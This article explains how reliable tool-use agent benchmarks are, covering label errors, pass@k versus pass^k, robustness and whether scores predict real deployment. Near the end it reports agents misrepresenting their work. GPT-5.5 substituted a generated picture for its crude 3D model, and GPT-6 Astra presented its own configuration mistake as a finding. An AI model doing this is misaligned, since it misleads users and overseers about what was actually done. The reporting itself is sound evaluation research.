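Labels can be wrong in a large share of a benchmark's tasks. Princeton HAL, which runs a leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original tau-bench airline set on its *Benchmark* page for that set. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the requested action impossible. HAL now also offers a version with only the other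 26 tasks.

Errors like these put a ceiling on scores, because an agent that does the right thing is marked as failing. *SABER* (2025) identified such a ceiling in tau-bench and released a corrected set of tasks, tau-Bench Verified. The benchmark's maintainers then used that analysis for their own corrections. The project's README, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes to airline, retail and banking tasks in the new version, tau3-bench. These fixes include removing incorrect expected actions, rewriting ambiguous instructions and fixing impossible constraints. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates the release to March 2026 and says the maintainers have marked the original repository as outdated.

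ToolBench's labels are also somewhat outdated and unreliable, according to *SEAL*. In its tests of GPT-4 Turbo, only 31% to 44% of the arguments exactly matched the labels, although the judge passed 68% to 82% of the requests. The two scores were much closer on another dataset, APIGen. Valid alternative calls or a lenient judge could also explain part of the gap on ToolBench.

Correcting a benchmark's errors doesn't always change how agents rank. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. The maintainers' release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026) describes one task whose instructions asked for a query in one database language while its tests expected another. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The correlation between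 the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

This may be because most of the defects affected all the agents similarly. Defects in other benchmarks may affect some agents more than others. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites an audit of database queries in which correcting the questions and reference answers could change the ranking of methods. Even when the ranking stays the same, scores from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 can't be compared, because an agent could gain several points from the repairs alone.

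## Success once and success every time

Even if every verdict is correct, an average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent would pass the same task again. An agent with a 60% pass rate may complete the same 60% of tasks every time, or it may complete any given task about six times in ten. Two other scores help distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a benchmark.

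### Two agents that both average 60%

Let $p_i$ be the chance that an agent completes task $i$ in one attempt, and $T$ the number of tasks. If attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i^k$$

With a single attempt, the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time both equal the average pass rate. Suppose agent A always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, while agent B has a 0.6 chance of completing each task.

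| | Average | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 |

A and B are the two extremes. Any other agent that averages 60% has a pass^3 between 0.216 and 0.60, and a pass@3 between 0.60 and 0.936.

Pass@k suits work where someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can have an agent write three versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests, so B would be more useful. Pass^k suits a service that handles the same request many times. An airline wants every customer with the same valid refund claim to get the refund, so it would prefer A. The airline could also learn which requests A can't handle and send those to its staff.

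The average is the relevant number for a customer with one request. Pass^k doesn't measure the chance of completing several different tasks in a row. If a customer sends three requests drawn at random from these tasks, A and B each have about a 22% chance of completing all three.

### Estimating the scores from recorded attempts

In practice, researchers don't know $p_i$. They run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) give these estimates for one task, which they then average over all tasks:

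$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$, and $n$ must be at least $k$. The estimate of pass^k is the share of those groups in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, there are ten groups of three, and only one consists entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 0.1. Only two attempts failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and pass@3 is 1.

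Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates pass^k on average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task and makes three attempts. The true pass^3 is 0.125, but $(c/3)^3$ averages 0.25. The estimate above is 1 if all three attempts succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.125.

### From tau-bench to current agents

Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k when they introduced tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that checks the final database. On its 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o averaged 61.2%, but its pass^8 was below 25%. With a 61.2% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

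Later models are more consistent on this kind of task. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, averaged 90% and 86% on tau2-bench, with pass^3 at 82% and 76%. The tasks also changed between the two versions of the benchmark, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

Large differences still appear on harder tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked the final records.

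| Model | Average | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra behaves more like agent A and Kimi more like agent B. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only about 11% every time.

These figures aren't comparable with pass^3 scores. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each attempt at every task would have a pass^3 of 86% but a pass^20 of 36%.

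Han and colleagues also ran each task more than once on RideWay, their taxi-booking benchmark, giving 24 models three attempts at each of 58 tasks. They sorted the models into four groups of six by average success rate.

| Models | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest six | 82.9% | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.227 |
| Upper middle six | 75.5% | 0.911 | 0.580 | 0.331 |
| Lower middle six | 53.3% | 0.727 | 0.342 | 0.385 |
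| Lowest six | 15.7% | 0.267 | 0.058 | 0.209 |

The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is largest in the middle groups partly for a mathematical reason. For a task with success probability $p$, the gap is

$$1-(1-p)^3-p^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

which is 0 for a task the agent always or never completes and peaks at 0.75 when $p$ is 0.5. A model that averages 53.3% would have a gap of about 0.75 if all tasks were equally hard for it. The actual gap in that group is about half as large, so these models fall between agents A and B.

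Two models with similar averages can rank differently on the two scores. Kimi K2.6 averaged 61.5% on RideWay and Gemma 4 26B averaged 60.3%. Gemma completed more tasks at least once (48 against 44), but Kimi completed more tasks all three times (27 against 19). With only 58 tasks, some of that difference could be due to chance. Inconsistent verdicts from the judge models could also lower pass^3.

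Consistency can be much worse when the simulated customer is difficult. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), where the customers express emotions, the strongest agents completed only about a third of the tasks in all three attempts.

Passes from a single run can therefore be misleading. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 68 of 180 passes recorded on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks changed score band across five runs, including 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1. Some passes in a single run are lucky, so we should expect a somewhat lower pass rate when those tasks are repeated. If agent B repeated only the tasks it had passed, it would pass about 60% of them again.

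### Repeatability and robustness

Repeating a task under the same conditions measures repeatability but not robustness, which is an agent's ability to succeed when conditions change. For example, the user might reword the request, the tools might appear in a different order, the documentation might change or a call might fail. An agent might always succeed when a user writes "cancel my subscription" but always fail when the request is worded as "end my plan". It would still get a perfect pass^k on a benchmark that used only the first wording.

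Papers don't always distinguish consistency across repeated attempts from robustness to changes in the input. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts tau2-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average pass rate and calls the result "robustness", although this ratio compares repeated attempts at the same task. Tau-bench's pass^k reflects some of both, because a language model plays the customer and can phrase its messages differently each time.

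To separate the causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, using 400 ToolBench requests from two single-tool groups. They counted a task as a success if the agent used all the tools experts had marked as necessary, so their scores don't measure whether the user got a correct answer. The table gives success rates on the 200 requests in I1-Inst.

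| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 40.0% |
| Shorter request | 49.5% | 38.0% |
| Longer request | 50.5% | 37.0% |
| Tools in random order | 51.0% | 32.5% |
| Extra tools from the same category | 51.0% | 33.0% |
| Extra tools from other categories | 47.0% | 37.5% |

Every change lowered the score, but only two of the ten drops were statistically significant in the team's tests: GPT-3.5's with tools from other categories and DeepSeek's with tools from the same category. On the other 200 requests, shuffling the tools had a larger effect on DeepSeek, whose success rate fell from 41% to 27%.

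Huang and colleagues also changed the instructions that explain how to call tools. More detailed instructions raised Llama 3 70B's success rate from 8% to 30%. Using the same instructions in place of OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls lowered the success rate of one version of GPT-3.5 from 55% to 40%. A comparison of models under one set of instructions can therefore favour whichever model those instructions suit.

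### What breaks newer agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 26 airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 from GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search and code.

The team ran each task five times without changes, then made three kinds of change separately. They reworded requests with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They renamed tool parameters and changed the format of dates and results. They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors. For each change, the robustness score is

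$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the change}}{\text{accuracy without it}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 60% to 54% scores 0.9.

Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when Rabanser and colleagues changed the tool formats or injected faults. The models differed much more in how well they handled reworded requests, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of calls, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a completely different web search.

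The fault test may have been easier than it sounds. The software selected 20% of calls for a fault, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see an error only if all three retries failed:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

If the software worked this way, only about 2% of calls returned an injected error, and an agent that made ten calls had about a 19% chance of getting at least one. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents handle frequent failures well.

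Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability with the average of $(2p_i-1)^2$ over all tasks. With the true probabilities, agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.04. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so this score is useful only alongside the pass rate. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

Results can be much more consistent on short tasks. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on 150 BFCL function-calling tasks, with the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the model, only one to four tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Small changes to the request, such as adding a neutral label or a reminder to use the tools, barely affected the average score but did change which tasks passed. The published figures imply that Gemini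 3.5 Flash gave different results on about 1% of tasks between two runs with the same wording, and on about 3% to 4% between two wordings.

An agent has fewer chances to go wrong on a BFCL task than in a long tau-bench conversation, so high repeatability on BFCL doesn't imply high repeatability on tau-bench.

### Why more attempts don't replace more tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work an agent might do, and a different sample would give a different score. For one attempt at each of $T$ tasks, the standard error of a pass rate $p$ is

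$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. An agent that passes 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

Running each task $n$ times reduces only part of this uncertainty:

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ between tasks}}{T} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nT}$$

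More attempts shrink the second term, which comes from chance within each task, but not the first, which comes from the choice of tasks. The table gives the standard errors for agents A and B, assuming that A can complete 60% of all tasks of this kind.

| | 100 tasks, 1 attempt each | 100 tasks, 20 attempts each | 2,000 tasks, 1 attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
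| Agent B | 4.9 points | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |

Repeating A's tasks adds no information, because A gets the same result on a given task every time. Repeating B's tasks adds as much information as adding new ones, but only because all tasks are equally hard for B.

The 104 travel and hotel booking tasks in Li, Ko and colleagues' benchmark show the same pattern. After 20 attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra's standard error was 4.7 points, barely below the 4.9 points expected from one attempt. Kimi-K3's results varied more between attempts, so repeating the tasks reduced its standard error from about 4.8 points to 3.1.

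A score that changes little when researchers rerun the benchmark can still be imprecise. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate web interfaces, two runs on the same 278 tasks differed by at most 1.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's average of 86.7% in one setting had a 95% interval from 82.9% to 90.3%.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks can be more precise than comparing them on different tasks. Suppose one agent passes 66 of 100 tasks and another passes 60. If they had attempted different tasks, the six-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. If they had attempted the same tasks and their results differed on only ten, with the first agent passing eight of those and the second passing two, the margin would be about six points. That is still too wide to be confident that the first agent is better.

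Confidence intervals also apply to future tasks only if those tasks resemble the ones in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.6% on Li, Ko and colleagues' retail tasks but 8.3% on their car-insurance tasks, a difference that no interval around the retail score would have predicted. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings can change with the sample of tasks and their mix of difficulty. More attempts are still necessary to measure pass^k, but a benchmark also needs more varied tasks to show how widely its result applies.

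### When retries help

Pass^k is arguably too strict for some tasks, because people can try again when an agent fails. For example, if a failed web search changes nothing and the user can see that the answer is missing, a second attempt requires only more time and money.

Retries depend on two things: someone must notice the failure, and it must be possible to undo its effects. Let $h$ be the chance that both are true after a failed attempt. If the agent has the same success probability $p$ each time, the chance of success with one retry is

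$$p + (1-p)\,h\,p$$

For agent B, a retry raises the success rate from 60% to 84% if $h$ is 1, but only to 72% if $h$ is 0.5. Retries don't help agent A, because it fails the same tasks every time.

Failures aren't always easy to notice. Li, Ko and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. For example, an agent might update the wrong record and report success. In about 80% of failures, averaged across models, the main problem was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. A program that monitored tool calls might catch many of these failures, though agents can also hit errors during attempts that eventually succeed.

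Asking an agent whether it succeeded is often not enough to find out. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task. On tau-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to separate them. The test used only 26 tasks, so it could have missed small differences.

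Benchmarks also make retries look easier than they are, because they undo the effects of each attempt. *E-Bench* (2026) gives every attempt a fresh copy of the database, and Li, Ko and colleagues reset theirs too. Measuring repeatability requires this, but it means that pass@k scores retries from a clean start, which a real user may not get.

In one tau-bench task, a customer wanted to exchange two items from the same order, but the shop's rules allowed only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged the first item separately, so it could no longer exchange the second. The next attempt in the benchmark would start with the original order and could succeed, but a real customer would have no exchange left.

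## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real use

A company wants an agent to handle its customers' bookings and sees that one model passes 80% of the tasks on a tool-use benchmark. It can expect the model to complete about 80% of real bookings only if five assumptions hold:

1. The score is correct, so about 80% of the attempts really succeeded.
2. The benchmark's tasks resemble the customers' requests.
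3. The benchmark's tools behave like the company's own.
4. An attempt that passes gives customers what they want.
5. The model does equally well with tools and requests that are new to it.

If the company only wants to choose between models, it just needs the benchmark to rank them correctly. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on the benchmark but complete 50%, 40% and 30% of real bookings, the benchmark overstates each model's success rate by 40 percentage points but still ranks them correctly. Evidence that scores are too high therefore doesn't show that they rank the wrong model first.

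### Comparing scores with results in use

The most direct test would be to correlate agents' benchmark scores with their success in deployment. Qin and colleagues didn't do this for ToolBench, and Li and colleagues didn't do it for API-Bank. Guo and colleagues compared judge models with annotators and simulated APIs with real ones, but not benchmark scores with deployed agents' results. Any prediction of success in use from these papers therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

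Such a study would be hard to do well because companies tend to deploy only agents that did well in testing. Among agents that score between 85% and 90%, differences in instructions or customers could easily affect performance more than differences in ability. A weak correlation between scores and performance in that group wouldn't show that an agent scoring 30% would have done just as well.

A test result led to actual use in one small case at Epoch AI, a research group. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the group's own work. Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so the team removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The test task here was the real task, whereas a ToolBench request about cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston is much further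 from anything a company would deploy an agent to do.

### Tasks, customers and tools

Scores are often incorrect. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts disputed 18.5% of verdicts. Readers often can't check a score themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026 and graded one as verified and three as flawed. The other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

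Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work outside coding. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but they describe the tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job. ToolBench's requests are even more self-contained, because each is a single message meant to include every detail the agent needs.

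Clearly defined tasks probably raise benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues found that, on Epoch's own work, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When they gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new graphic, it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one.

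Benchmarks that include a customer, such as tau-bench and RideWay, simulate the customer with a language model, which may be more patient than a real customer or reveal details in a more convenient order. Mu and colleagues' experiment showed that live interaction can lower scores, but it compared live conversations with finished ones, so it doesn't show how well a simulated customer stands in for a real one.

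A benchmark's tools can also make its scores a poor guide to real use. *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song et al., 2025) set out to reproduce 33 tool-use benchmarks and found that many simulate their tools and mainly check whether the call and its arguments are right. An agent can score well on such a benchmark without ever handling a slow service or a confusing reply. Benchmarks that use live services avoid this problem but go out of date as the services change.

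A score also depends on the software that runs the model. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a Coding Agent Index that runs GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code, which is close to what a programmer who buys one of these products would get. For EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office work in business software, Artificial Analysis (2026) runs every model in the same program, Stirrup, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. A company that connects a model to its own software could get a different result from the one on either benchmark.

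### When programmers review code that passed

Coding agents use tools such as a file viewer and a terminal, and benchmarks usually use automatic tests to mark their attempts as pass or fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared those test results with human review. Its findings are only indirect evidence about ToolBench and API-Bank because the tasks are different, but they test the assumption that a passing attempt is good enough to use.

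METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, from three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether each came from a person or an AI. The published counts imply that the models passed the automatic tests on an average of 56% of the 95 issues, but the maintainers would have accepted changes for only about 21%.

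Part of that gap comes from strict or inconsistent reviewing. When METR gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which left a gap of 24 percentage points between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate. Even after that adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept.

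The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Models with similar automatic scores can still differ in these ways. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Claude models. A project with strict standards could therefore have good reason to prefer one of two models with nearly equal scores.

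The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, but this result depended on which models METR included.

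METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller comparison, had a more extreme result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes. Four of these had passed the tests, but none was ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had problems with documentation.

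METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passes, while the tasks in the study had taken developers an average of 1.3 hours. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that a pass can save someone time even when the result isn't finished.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for a particular change may reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's 2026 study, where only one of 27 issues had a change that failed the tests but that the maintainers accepted.

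The same gap between passing and being useful can arise in tool use. An agent might book the right flight but not mention that the customer can't cancel it. The database would hold the correct booking, so the attempt would pass, but the customer might have chosen another flight if they had known.

### New tools and new tasks

A model can also score well because its training data resembles the test. Qin and colleagues trained ToolLLaMA on more than 16,000 APIs from RapidAPI, and it slightly outscored ChatGPT on ToolBench under the original pass rules. Chen and colleagues rebuilt ToolLLaMA from a newer base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the rebuilt version on three other benchmarks.

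| Test | Cases failed |
|---|---|
| SealTools | 22.9% |
| RapidAPI functions in BFCL | 25.7% |
| RoTBench, a test of robustness | 86.6% |

The BFCL functions come from the same marketplace as the training data. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model failed to generalise, since a person who had mastered 16,000 tools would quickly learn another of the same kind. They report 28 failures in 70 cases, which would be 40%, but the percentage they give matches 18 of 70 (about 26%), so the 28 is probably a misprint. With 18 failures in 70 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 17% and 37%.

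The result shows that training on thousands of tools doesn't guarantee reliable use of a new one. It is weaker evidence that the tools' novelty caused the failures, because the paper gives no comparable failure rate for tools the model had trained on, and that rate might also be a quarter. Some failures may also have come from mistakes in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues attribute at least 10% of the failures they examined across benchmarks to such mistakes.

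The model's most common error on BFCL was copying information from the request straight into an argument without checking which format the tool required. For example, it might enter "next Friday" where the tool needs a date in numbers. ToolBench's requests include concrete values for the arguments, so the model may have learned to copy because copying worked well enough during training.

The comparison is cleaner for retrievers, the programs that search for tools. In *SEAL*, Kim and colleagues found that a retriever trained on ToolBench beat OpenAI's general text-embedding model on three benchmarks built from RapidAPI, but did significantly worse than that model on one built from OpenAI plugins. The advantage from training in this comparison depended on the source of the tools.

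New tasks can change scores even when the type of work stays the same. Mercor, which sells data for training and testing models, extended GDPval, a public benchmark of office work, with tasks it kept private. GDPval isn't a tool-use benchmark, but comparing the public and private tasks shows how much a score can depend on which tasks are used.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's extended set | Drop in points |
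|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is −0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. This is mostly because Fable 5 goes from last to first. Among the other four models, the correlation is 0.6, and changes in their order mean little because they were within 1.5 points of each other on the public tasks.

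Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they don't as easily explain why Fable 5 lost half as many points as the others. The other models may have trained on material close to the public tasks, or the new tasks may call for skills in which Fable 5 is stronger. Mercor's figures don't separate these explanations, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable.

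### How far benchmarks agree

If two benchmarks rank models in the same order, that order is less likely to come from the quirks of either one. ToolBench and API-Bank agree on the order of older models with large differences in ability. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 60% to 47% on API-Bank and by 39% to 34% on Du and colleagues' stricter version of ToolBench. Alpaca was far behind on API-Bank and scored zero on ToolBench.

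Model rankings are less stable when a model has trained on one benchmark's data or when scores are close. ToolLLaMA, for example, was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Qin and colleagues' results but behind GPT-3.5 in Du and colleagues', although both evaluations used ToolBench requests. Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't prove that either predicts performance in real use. Two benchmarks with clearly worded requests could agree closely, yet both fail to measure how an agent behaves when a customer is vague.

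Absolute scores differ much more than rankings do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a test that used real freelance projects and human judges. The table compares Fable 5's score on that test with its scores on three others.

| Test of Fable 5 | Type of work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | Office work | 78.6% |
| GDPval, Mercor's extended set | Office work | 65.3% |
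| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Multi-step changes in business software | 51% |
| Center for AI Safety's test | Freelance projects, such as designing a bathroom | 15.8% |

These tests use different scoring rules, so a fivefold difference in scores doesn't mean the model is five times better at office work than at freelance work. But all four are meant to resemble real work, and a buyer who saw only one score could expect the model to fail most tasks or complete most of them, depending on which score it was.

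### Two models with nearly the same index score

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded tests of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, run in November. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though their benchmark results put them in a rough tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

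That index is a composite of many benchmarks, not a tool-use benchmark, and has separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. The 17-point gap shows that equal scores on a broad index can accompany a large difference on particular work, but it doesn't measure how well ToolBench or API-Bank scores predict performance in real use.

Results for the previous versions of these models suggest that models with similar overall scores can differ in particular areas. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. The overall score wouldn't help someone who needs a model only for software or only for mathematics.

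The index and the hand grading sometimes agree. In October, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which have similar index scores, both averaged 65% on Epoch's work. That round had only 11 tasks, so differences of about 60 points on three of them would be enough to produce an average gap of 17 points.

Another test of professional work ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although Kan and colleagues considered it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, whereas Epoch chose tasks from its own work. Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but neither gives a ranking that holds for all work.

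Epoch's 65% is the average share of requirements that a model's work met, such as the points an editor would check in a draft. This differs from a pass rate. If a pass required meeting every requirement, a model that met 65% of them on each task would have a pass rate of zero. Hong and colleagues note that if an employee had submitted any of the work behind Epoch's figure, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

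### Benchmarks in current use

Laboratories and independent testers now use harder tests than ToolBench and API-Bank. One is OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent operates a computer. OpenAI reports in its launch material for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

EnterpriseOps-Gym covers eight areas of business, including human resources and customer service, and checks the final state of the databases. When Artificial Analysis launched its version in July 2026, Fable 5 led with 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50%, GPT-5.5 with 47% and GLM-5.2, the best model with downloadable weights, with 43%. The one-point lead is weak evidence that Fable 5 is better than Gemini 3.5 Flash. These scores left plenty of room for improvement, though newer models have since come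 out.

In September, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 at 70 on the Coding Agent Index and GPT-6 Astra at 67, about the same as Fable 5 and Opus 5. Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5, which could matter more to a buyer than a few points on the index.

API-Bank no longer separates even small models well. In tests by Popescu and colleagues, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored within 1.2 points of each other on the benchmark's own checks. Its scores are therefore unlikely to give a useful ranking of the much stronger models that companies now deploy.

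ToolBench's tasks may still be hard enough to separate models, since GPT-4o averaged only 30.9% on one later version, but the original benchmark is difficult to run. Chen and colleagues found its code outdated and its connections to online services broken. The code also supported only closed models and ToolLLaMA, which took more than an hour per request on average in their set-up. Chen and colleagues also list API-Bank among the benchmarks whose released code or data is incomplete, although other teams have run parts of it.

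### What a pass leaves out

A pass gives little information about what else the agent did. Checking the final database can reveal unwanted changes to it, but not which records the agent read. An agent asked to move one patient's appointment might open ten other patients' files to find the right person. The appointment would be correct and the rest of the database unchanged, so the attempt would pass despite a serious breach of privacy.

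Benchmark scores can also miss whether an agent has more access than it should. In API-Bank's reminder example, the user gives the agent a password, which the agent exchanges for an access token. Call accuracy measures whether the agent made the calls correctly, not whether it should have had the password. An agent can also get full marks while using an administrator's account for a task that needs only ordinary access, though a later mistake with that account could do far more damage than one with ordinary access.

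Pass rates also count every failure equally, whatever it costs. If failure type $j$ has probability $p_j$ and costs $c_j$, the expected cost of failure per task is

$$C = \sum_j p_j c_j$$

In this invented example, two agents each handle 1,000 refund requests. When an agent gives up, a staff member takes over, which costs $5. A refund to the wrong person costs $200.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
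| Completed correctly | 950 | 970 |
| Gave up | 50 | 20 |
| Paid the wrong person | 0 | 10 |
| Pass rate | 95% | 97% |
| Total cost of failures | $250 | $2,100 |

B has the higher pass rate, but its failures cost more than eight times as much. It would be cheaper only if a wrong refund cost less than $15. Benchmarks seldom include the information needed to calculate this, because the cost depends on the company as well as the agent.

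Honesty about failure also matters, because a user who knows a task failed can do something about it. In the freelance test, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and an image made from it. The 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, but GPT-5.5 also submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator instead of from the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but still considers human judges necessary.

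An agent can mislead its user without faking anything. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". A pass rate would record the same failure whether an agent admitted such a shortfall or hid it.

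### What the scores are good for

A company can still use benchmarks to rule out models that have no chance of doing the job. On 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 6.9% and GPT-4o in 47.6%. That gap of 41 points has a margin of error of about eight, and modest flaws in the labels would be unlikely to reverse it. The company could not infer from these scores how many of its own customers' requests either model would complete, but it could reasonably drop Llama 3.1 8B before testing further.

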